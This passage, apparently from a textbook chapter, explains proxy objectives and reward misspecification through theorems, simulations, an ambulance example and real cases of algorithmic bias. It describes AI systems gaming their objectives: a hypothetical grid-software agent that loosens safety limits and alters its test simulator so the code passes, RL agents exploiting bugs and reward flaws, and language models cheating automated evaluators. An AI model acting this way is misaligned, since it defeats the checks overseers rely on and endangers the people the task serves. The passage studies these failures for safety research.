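| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 8 | −1.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 10 | −13.06 |

The first two steps help because rested crews gain little from more rest, while the town and the call centre need the time. Utility peaks at step 2 with an equal split, which is the best feasible state. After that, the service takes rest from tired crews to improve things that are already good. The proxy rises by two at every step, so a manager who watches only the proxy cannot see that utility falls after step 2.

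The early gains depend on the starting point. A service that began with the equal split would lose utility from the first step.

### When the loss has no limit

How far utility falls in this example depends on how far crew rest can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns this dependence. They call optimisation *u-costly*, for some level of utility u, if every path on which the proxy score tends to its highest value takes true utility to u or below in the limit. (On a path where the score keeps returning towards its highest value without settling, utility must keep falling to u or arbitrarily close to it.) The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

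1. For every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
2. For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly if b_k < B.

A set of this kind is compact if it is closed and bounded, so the first condition roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. The set is defined without the lower bounds b_i.

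The first condition implies the second. By compactness, one of the feasible states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score in that set. If b_k is low enough, the robot can lower the omitted attribute k from its level in that state and raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. A robot that keeps raising its score must therefore leave the set permanently.

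In the ambulance example, B is about −1.5 when u = 0. If crew rest can fall below that, optimising the proxy ends with negative utility.

In any one world the lower bounds are fixed, and utility cannot fall below its value when every attribute is at its bound. The theorem is about worlds with different bounds. It shows that however bad an outcome someone names, a low enough bound on one omitted attribute guarantees an outcome at least that bad. The common summary that utility falls without limit therefore does not hold within a single world.

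Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition for compactness, based on an attribute's *sensitivity*. This is the utility that a small increase in the attribute adds, divided by the amount of the constraint it uses. Compactness holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute; each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows, and tends to zero; and every attribute uses up the constraint at no less than some fixed positive rate. The staff-time example meets all three requirements.

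Their own illustration is a content recommendation system. True utility is the sum of four attributes the designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, its optimum has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. The loss stops there even if the lower bounds are far below zero, because cutting diversity below zero would increase its square and leave less room for revenue and engagement quality. This constraint therefore violates the model's assumption that C increases with every attribute, and the example shows that a proxy can cause harm but not that the harm can be unlimited.

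*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm and argues that compactness is the wrong condition, because it is too weak to guarantee a loss in a particular world. In one example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can fall below zero. Optimising the proxy ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, with the lower bound on y limiting the damage. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each.

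Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. Neth replaces x + y with a function that ranks states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, although the proxy still leads to the same state.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today and every feasible state in which it is at that bound is worse than today's. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that omitted attributes end at their lower bounds, so under this condition optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The assumption is close to the conclusion, so it explains little about why such worlds should be common, but people can check whether it holds. For example, if crew rest cannot fall below zero, the ambulance managers need only compare today's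 utility with 1.75, the best they could get with rest at zero. They would gain from optimising the proxy if they began at step 0 and lose if they began at step 2.

### Where the premises fail

Four premises support the argument for unlimited harm, and each fails for some realistic systems.

**More of each attribute is always better.** This is false of blood glucose, for example. An insulin pump has to keep it within a range, because both high and low levels are dangerous. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's remark, considers an AI that has to make exactly 15 widgets instead of as many as possible. Ordinary methods can produce 15, so the AI seems to have little reason to do anything extreme. But suppose its penalty is (v − 15)², where v is the number it makes. The expected penalty is then

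var(v) + (E[v] − 15)²

where E[v] is the average output and var(v) is its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuates. Ordinary production can bring the second term to zero. The AI can still reduce the first by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing anyone who might interrupt the work. A target therefore avoids one extreme and may encourage another. This matters little for a pump that can only deliver insulin, but more for a system with many ways to affect the world.

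**Attributes compete for resources.** Software that minimises fuel use on delivery routes also keeps carbon emissions low, because emissions rise and fall with the fuel burned. A company that cares about emissions loses nothing by leaving them out of this objective. Drivers' rest breaks do compete with saving fuel, because a detour to a lay-by uses some. Engineers therefore have to check separately whether each omitted goal competes with the objective for resources.

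Competition for resources alone does not make a proxy harmful either. In another of Neth's examples, x and y share a budget of 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Moving a unit from x to y raises true utility by one, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximum at the same point, whatever the lower bounds are. The proxy can do harm only if, at some point, moving a unit from x to y lowers true utility.

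**Optimisation continues without a stop.** Developers of language models often limit optimisation, usually by ending training early or by penalising the model for moving far from the version that existed before reinforcement learning (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes only the limit, not how quickly optimisation approaches it, so it doesn't show whether such a model has passed its peak. A solver for a small problem can't be stopped partway in the same way. The placement software finds its optimum in a single run and gives the managers no intermediate placements at which to stop.

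**Omitted attributes can fall indefinitely.** The placement software cannot station fewer than zero ambulances in the countryside, so once every vehicle is in town, optimising the objective further cannot make rural response times any worse. This limits the total loss, but it doesn't help a patient who needs an ambulance within 14 minutes. The argument for unlimited loss requires attributes that can fall very far, whereas an alignment obstacle requires only that they can fall below the level the critical goal needs.

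### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Once stakeholders have named an omitted goal, designers can add it to the objective or make it a constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies for when the proxy has to stay incomplete. For both, they still assume the compactness condition, and also that U and C are smooth (twice continuously differentiable), U is concave and C is convex. Concavity and convexity mean, roughly, that each extra unit of an attribute raises U by no more than the previous unit did, and raises C by no less.

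The first remedy limits the robot's impact by requiring it to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. The human sets the proxy equal to true utility with those attributes fixed at that level. The proxy and true utility then agree on every state the robot is allowed to reach, so raising the proxy also raises true utility. However, the robot must leave unchanged a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do reliably.

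Limiting impact also rules out beneficial trades. At step 0 of the staff-time example, crew rest uses the whole budget. If the robot has to keep rest at 6, it can increase town cover or call handling only by cutting the other, and utility stays at 0.98. The service avoids the collapse at step 5 but misses the improvement at step 2.

The other remedy is for the human to inspect the state at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot can be wasteful, because it could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the human's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which never moves to a state when another feasible state has at least as high a proxy score, changes no attribute by more and changes at least one by less. Such a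 robot lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy gain requires.

With an efficient robot, the human should build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, all of which must be strictly more sensitive than the rest. Any increase in the proxy then also increases true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to where it started. The human has to check before the robot can leave this safe neighbourhood, which limits how fast the robot may change the world. The robot must also not interfere with the human's ability to change its proxy. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

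In the staff-time example, the sensitivities at step 0 are about 0.69 for town cover, 0.69 for call handling and 0.01 for rest, so a proxy made up of the first two is the right choice. At step 2 all three are about 0.17, so the guarantee stops holding exactly at the best state. The original proxy was adequate until then, and the service only needed to know when to stop using it.

Either remedy alone can improve utility, but neither is certain to reach the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under the assumptions behind both remedies, combining them makes utility converge to its highest feasible value. At each step, the human builds the proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others constant.

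Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack information that the combined method needs. To find the sensitivities, the human must be able to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility. People who could do that might simply put every attribute in the objective. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proxy with every attribute can still lead to a very bad outcome if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rates.

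Neth suggests a less demanding procedure, in which people stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse overall and then look for a better proxy. They only have to tell whether things are getting better or worse, but the first change they notice may already be harmful, and in the ambulance service it might be a death.

### Fixed objectives and catastrophe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that more of each attribute is better. Marklund and colleagues drop this assumption and ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely optimise it.

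The agent chooses a policy, which leads to an outcome. The true reward r\* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer cannot write r\* down, so the agent maximises the expected value of a proxy reward r̂. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on the actions that produced it. After the designer fixes r̂, the agent learns its environment perfectly and finds the best policy for r̂.

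Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without information about either the environment or people's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about preferences or the environment. That agent might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. They assume that V̄ is not negative.

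The main theorem has three conditions:

- The agent's expected true reward is at least V†, so it avoids catastrophe.
- The true reward is independent of which probability distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another and follow the same probability distribution.

Under these conditions,

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

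The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is a lower bound on the number of bits the designer must supply. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability V† is from one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. D becomes large as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches zero. The number p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome. An outcome's expected attainability is the probability that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

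The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If only one outcome in a thousand is attainable, a single safe outcome chosen in advance will almost certainly not be. The designer needs a list of roughly a thousand safe outcomes, so that the agent can use an alternative when its first choice is impossible.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective measures the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designers could fix this fault once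 they knew about it, but the theorem concerns how many possible faults they would have to rule out beforehand.

The number of bits this takes depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real system. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures by suggesting that a single outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome takes far fewer bits than writing one out in full, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

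The assumption that rewards are independent is also very strong, because it means that learning how people feel about one blackout reveals nothing about how they would feel about another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes belong to known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, with p now measuring how easily the agent can reach a group. They argue that 1/p would remain large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. However, if people judge outcomes by a few broad features, a group may be so large that a capable agent can nearly always reach some part of it, which would make 1/p close to one.

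Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, this work needs no shared resource and no attributes that can fall indefinitely, and it covers rewards learned from human feedback as well as formulas written by hand. But its rewards are bounded, so the harm is too, and its conclusion concerns an average over possible preferences and environments. By contrast, the earlier theorem applies to every incomplete proxy in a world that meets its conditions. Neither theorem implies the other, because the earlier one assumes orderly values and the newer one assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. For the placement software, 1/p is one because the managers can choose any feasible placement with certainty. The newer bound is therefore nearly uninformative, even though an alignment obstacle exists.

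Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law, which resembles the rise and fall of utility in the staff-time example. If the agent is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed policies, then however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and penalty strength produces an expected true reward above V₀. The theorem requires a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they would actually perform. It doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be.

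Both theorems concern a proxy that the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid catastrophe by continuing to learn people's preferences as it works, but leave to future research when this would succeed. They also note that developers usually train AI systems for a limited time and then deploy them with fixed parameters. Such a system does not explicitly optimise its reward after deployment, but they leave open whether it might still behave as if it did.

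## Goals measured or weighted wrongly

An objective can contain a term for a goal and still lead the system to violate it. The ambulance managers' formula includes rural response times, yet the software that minimises it leaves rural areas without cover. Four faults, each in a different part of the goal model, can cause this: a wrong weight, a wrong measure, a wrong scope, and a subgoal treated as the final goal.

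### Where each fault sits in a goal model

An objective has a wrong weight when it includes the relevant goals but gets their relative importance wrong. In the goal model, these goals are subgoals of the same parent. An AND-refinement requires all of them, whereas a weighted sum lets a gain on one make up for a loss on another. The managers gave rural response times a weight of 0.1 because a tenth of calls are rural. With a weight of 0.2, the software would have split the fleet, because the split would have scored 0.8 · 8 + 0.2 · 12 = 8.8, lower than the all-in-town placement's 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 30 = 10.

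A wrong measure is a quantity that stands in for the goal but does not reliably track it. The fault lies in the domain assumption that the two go together. Ambulance software that minimised the distance to each caller would rely on the assumption that nearby vehicles arrive soon, which is false when a river with no bridge separates the vehicle from the caller. In medical prediction this fault is known as label bias, which *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines as training a model on a biased stand-in for the outcome it would ideally predict.

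An objective has the wrong scope when it measures the right quantity but covers only some of the places, times or people in the goal. The ambulance goal covers every life-threatening call, so an objective computed only from daytime calls would let the software remove night cover.

The remaining fault is rewarding a subgoal that people want only because it helps achieve its parent goal. Mobilising an ambulance quickly matters because it helps the ambulance arrive quickly. Dispatch software that earned a point for every vehicle mobilised within three minutes could repeatedly send out and recall the same ambulance, earning a point each time while the patient waited.

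### Nine proxies in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, introduced three of these categories under the names misweighting, ontological misspecification (a wrong measure) and scope misspecification. There were already many anecdotes about agents that exploit flaws in their rewards, but little systematic study of when this happens. Pan and colleagues therefore built nine faulty proxies for four simulations:

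- In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of a few automated cars among others that drive as people do. One version has a slip road where cars merge, and another has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one.
- In the epidemic simulation, based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the current social-distancing rules.
- In the blood-glucose simulation, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes.
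- In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

For each proxy, the researchers also wrote down a true reward. They trained agents on the proxy alone, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They then scored the agents on both rewards. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. The table shows whether true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

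| Simulation | Proxy | Fault | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high mean speed instead of short journeys | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weight | No | No |
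| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival with little shooting instead of points | Measure | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Uses medical risk instead of expected cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies failed. When the proxy was mean speed, small networks learned to merge an automated car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

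A simplified calculation shows why this raises the proxy. Suppose twenty cars each have 10 km to drive. If the automated car merges, all twenty travel at 90 km/h and take 6.7 minutes. If it stops, the other nineteen travel at 100 km/h, and the mean speed rises to 95 km/h. Each of the nineteen saves 40 seconds, but if the automated car waits an hour before setting off, the mean journey time rises to 9 minutes. A stopped car can lower the mean speed only so far, because speed cannot fall below zero, but its journey time can grow without limit.

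In four of the five failures, true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions and report that the agent's behaviour typically changed qualitatively at the same point. The merging example suggests why the decline can be sudden. An agent either merges or stops, so the best-scoring behaviour it can find changes all at once when the network is large enough to find the stopping strategy. The ambulance software makes a similar jump when the rural share of calls crosses one in seven. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning.

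The smaller networks also provide evidence that the failure was not caused by a lack of ability. They merged the car successfully but scored lower on the proxy, so a better outcome was available and the objective ranked it below the worse one. A passenger who never gets onto the motorway has a strong complaint, but a fall in true reward does not always violate a critical goal. In the blood-glucose simulation, larger networks used more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and at those prices the extra insulin cost more than it saved. That is a failure for a patient who has to minimise spending, but many others would prefer the safer treatment.

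Three of the four wrong measures and the single wrong scope did harm, but only one of the four wrong weights did. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to rank the faults, and some of the classifications are debatable. The epidemic proxy that ignores political cost omits a goal, so it belongs with the earlier omissions. The wrong weight in Riverraid counts as harmless because true reward did not fall as networks grew, but when the researchers varied the length of training, true reward rose at first and then fell. Increasing other kinds of capability also lowered true reward. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic simulation lowered it while the proxy score stayed roughly constant, and more testing for infection in the epidemic simulation lowered it slightly.

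The other Riverraid proxy was harmless for a different reason. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing more checkpoints, even though they seldom fired. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from flawed environments because designers repair a reward by changing what they reward, and an environment by fixing bugs or adding constraints. But it calls the boundary fuzzy, since rewards and constraints together define the task. The four faults concern the reward.

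### Capability in later experiments

Later work supports the finding that greater capability can expose a faulty proxy, but not a general rule that more capable agents do worse. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited a set of simple grid-world safety tests and concluded that such failures are a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models and do not depend on particular training choices. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in model size in a coding environment. Visible cheating appeared only in models that also showed a measurable grasp of how to exploit the automatic evaluator.

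*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in long programming tasks. Weak and strong models both did almost perfectly on the tests they could see, but the weaker models did much worse on hidden tests of the same specification. Even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

These results probably differ from Pan and colleagues' because the true goal is harder to achieve. Even a small network could merge a car, so extra capability mainly helped the agent exploit the proxy. Writing a large program that works in general is difficult, so extra capability also helps a model do what its users want. Part of the weaker models' gap therefore comes from their inability to do the task. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) adds evidence that cheating depends on how much reward is available for correct solutions. It limited how many correct solutions could count towards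 each training update, and the lower the limit, the sooner two small language models went back to cheating. When the problems were easier, one of the two never went back to cheating.

### Predicting cost in place of need

A wrong measure has also affected patients in the United States. Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to score patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

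The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they could see the software's inputs, its objective and its predictions, as well as what later happened to the patients. The parts of the case fit the relation D, S ⊨ R:

- The software's task (S) was to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race as an input.
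- The goal (R) was to identify the patients with the greatest health needs. A critical part of it, on any reasonable view, is that equally sick patients should have the same chance of extra care whatever their race.
- The assumption (D) that linked them was that equally sick patients cost the same.

The software predicted costs well, and patients with similar scores had roughly the same costs whatever their race. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But costs did not reflect health needs equally across races. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system, which had given Black patients reason to distrust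 it.

As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

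That simulation measures the disparity but does not provide a new algorithm. In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the variable they predicted. The table describes patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Variable predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
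|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The table also helps show why this is an alignment obstacle and not poor prediction. The model that best identified the sickest patients was the worst at identifying the most expensive ones, so serving the goal meant scoring lower on the objective. A better cost predictor would have kept the disparity. In the researchers' words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

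The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers trained the model on an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This test used existing records, so it does not show how much patients' health would improve.

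Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

Cost was an understandable choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning. Cost also correlates strongly with need, so it looked like a safe proxy for need.

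A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, re-examines this case and reports that its method could identify the least biased of the three variables from only 1,024 patient records. However, whoever runs such a check has to supply the alternative variables. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because the programme exists to help people and the sickest patients may not be the ones it helps most.

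### Treating a means as the end

Designers often reward progress towards a result because the result itself comes late or rarely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can go badly wrong. It distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else.

The setting is a Markov decision process in which the agent earns a reward r(s) for being in state s. A policy's score is its average reward per step over the long run. Each state also has a value V\*(s), which is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that an agent can expect if it starts there and acts optimally. Reward and value can differ greatly, as with a dentist's chair, which has a low reward but a high value for someone with toothache.

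A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V\*

for some c > 0, some number k and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which does not change how it ranks policies. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy treats value entirely as if it were reward.

Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. The agent can stay there or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
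- The instrumental state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move to the terminal state.
- The terminal state has a large reward M. The agent returns to the common state on the next step.

The best policy is to always move, which gives an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, this is about 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental state and stay there, for an average of −1. Yet the instrumental state's value is nearly as high as the terminal state's, because the terminal state is only one step away. With these numbers, their values are about 16.8 and 18.9 higher than the common state's.

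Suppose a designer keeps the other two rewards correct but gives the instrumental state a proxy reward of q, to encourage the agent. Staying there earns q per step. Always moving earns (q + 20)/17 per step, because the agent spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Staying earns more once q exceeds 1.25. A proxy reward of 1.2 is harmless, but 1.3 makes the agent stay one step short of the goal forever.

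With the same numbers, the threshold for a proxy that fits the definition of conflation is a β of about 13%. This threshold falls as the terminal goal becomes harder to reach, and approaches 1/M (here 5%) as ε approaches zero. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is optimal for the proxy earns an average true reward of −1, the worst possible.

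Designers can introduce this fault by hand, but a system can also acquire it when it learns a reward function from people's choices. In a common method, people choose between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The method assumes that they judge only the rewards within each clip, although people also think about where a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals V\*, the optimal value function, plus a constant if people choose this way, each clip shows a single step from the same starting state, the comparisons connect all the states, and the data are unlimited. Reward and value are then completely conflated, while longer clips produce a mixture of the two.

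They identify two properties that make an environment susceptible:

1. Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Because of the first property, the agent can get more proxy reward by waiting one step short of the goal. If the agent could always leave the common state immediately (ε = 1), staying in the instrumental state would be the better policy only if the proxy reward for that state exceeded 10.

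The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both properties. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends and there is no more reward. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a reward function learned from human feedback, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that earns proxy reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient stops coming, so the system earns the most proxy reward by repeating this easy exercise and never moving on to the longer periods that treatment requires.

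The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work and expect real reward functions to conflate reward and value less neatly than their definition requires. The two properties are useful warning signs, but there is no proof yet that they are sufficient in other cases.

Designers can also reward progress safely. Marklund and colleagues cite a method by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) that does so without changing how the reward ranks policies. Roughly, the agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it moves back, so it would earn reward for climbing the ladder but not for standing at the top.

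### When an imperfect measure is good enough

A critic might object that every measure is imperfect, so engineers learn nothing from finding one of these faults. The objection has some merit under a strict definition. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective, and few practical measures could pass that test.

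But an optimiser returns only what is at the top of the ranking. Let f again be an objective for which low values are good, and X_G the set of feasible options that satisfy a critical goal G. Provided these minima exist, every optimum satisfies G exactly when

min f over X_G < min f over the options in X that violate G

The objective can rank everything else in the wrong order without violating the goal. In the choice between the two ambulance placements, the software splits the fleet whenever the rural weight is above 1/7, so the managers don't need to know the ideal weight as long as theirs exceeds 1/7.

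The same reasoning shows how much measurement error is tolerable. Suppose that f never differs by more than e from an accurate objective h, and that the best option satisfying G scores more than 2e lower on h than every option that violates G. Then every optimum of f satisfies G, because the error can raise the good option's score by at most e and lower a bad one's by at most e. With a rural weight of 0.2, the split wins by 10 − 8.8 = 1.2 minutes, so errors of less than 0.6 minutes in each score cannot change the result.

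This test covers every option available to the system, including those nobody has thought of. A larger network can carry out more strategies, which enlarges X, so a proxy that passes the test for one system may fail it for its successor. Mean speed, for example, failed as a proxy once the networks were large enough to stop the car.

A strong correlation between the proxy and the true objective does not guarantee that the proxy is safe to optimise. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs per agent and found it positive in most cases, including some where true reward fell as networks grew. The only negative correlation they found was in the merging simulation, between the reward for high mean speed and the reward for short journey time. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), however, found that higher average speed clearly went with shorter journeys. Both findings can hold because the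 correlation depends on the situations a policy leads to, and optimisation can change those situations. *Correlated Proxies* therefore measures the correlation under a base policy, such as typical human driving. It counts an optimised policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar reference point, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below this baseline is detrimental, while performance above it can be beneficial even if it is far from the best possible. This standard is sensible for soft goals but too weak for critical ones. Suppose that before the ambulance service bought its software, the mean response time was 6 minutes in town and 35 in the country. The all-in-town placement would reduce these to 5 and 30, which would be better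 for both areas, but the service would still break the 14-minute limit.

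## Whose goals count as critical

The ambulance managers and the rural residents would both refuse to give up the 14-minute limit, so that goal is easy to call critical. When stakeholders disagree, as they often do, whether there is an alignment obstacle depends on whose refusal counts. In the American health-care case, for example, the software had an alignment obstacle only if treating equally sick patients equally was a critical goal, and its designers had not included that goal in the objective. In August 2020, a dispute of this kind over an exam-grading algorithm in England forced the government to abandon it within four days.

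### Grades without exams

A levels are the exams that most English applicants to university take at about 18, with grades from A\* down to E and a U for a fail. Universities usually make offers before the exams, on condition that the applicant gets certain grades (Pénicaud, 2022, *Responsible Use of Algorithms in the Public Sector*). On 18 March 2020, the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then had to arrange grades for almost 275,000 pupils, who had 718,276 entries between them (an entry is one pupil taking one subject).

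Williamson directed Ofqual to maintain standards as far as possible and to ensure that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) lists five aims. Pupils should get the grades they would most likely have achieved. The method should be the same for as many pupils as possible, not systematically favour or disadvantage any group, be practical for the exam boards to carry out on time, and be easy to explain. Ofqual expected these aims to conflict at times.

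The top goal in the goal model is that pupils can move on to university or work with grades that people trust. Below it, four groups of stakeholders have goals of their own:

- The regulator wants the national distribution of grades to stay close to that of earlier years.
- Universities, and employers too, want an A to mean what it meant last year. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) promised them grades with "the same currency".
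- Schools want a common standard, so that pupils whose teachers grade cautiously do not lose out to pupils whose teachers grade generously.
- Pupils each want the grade that their own work would have earned.

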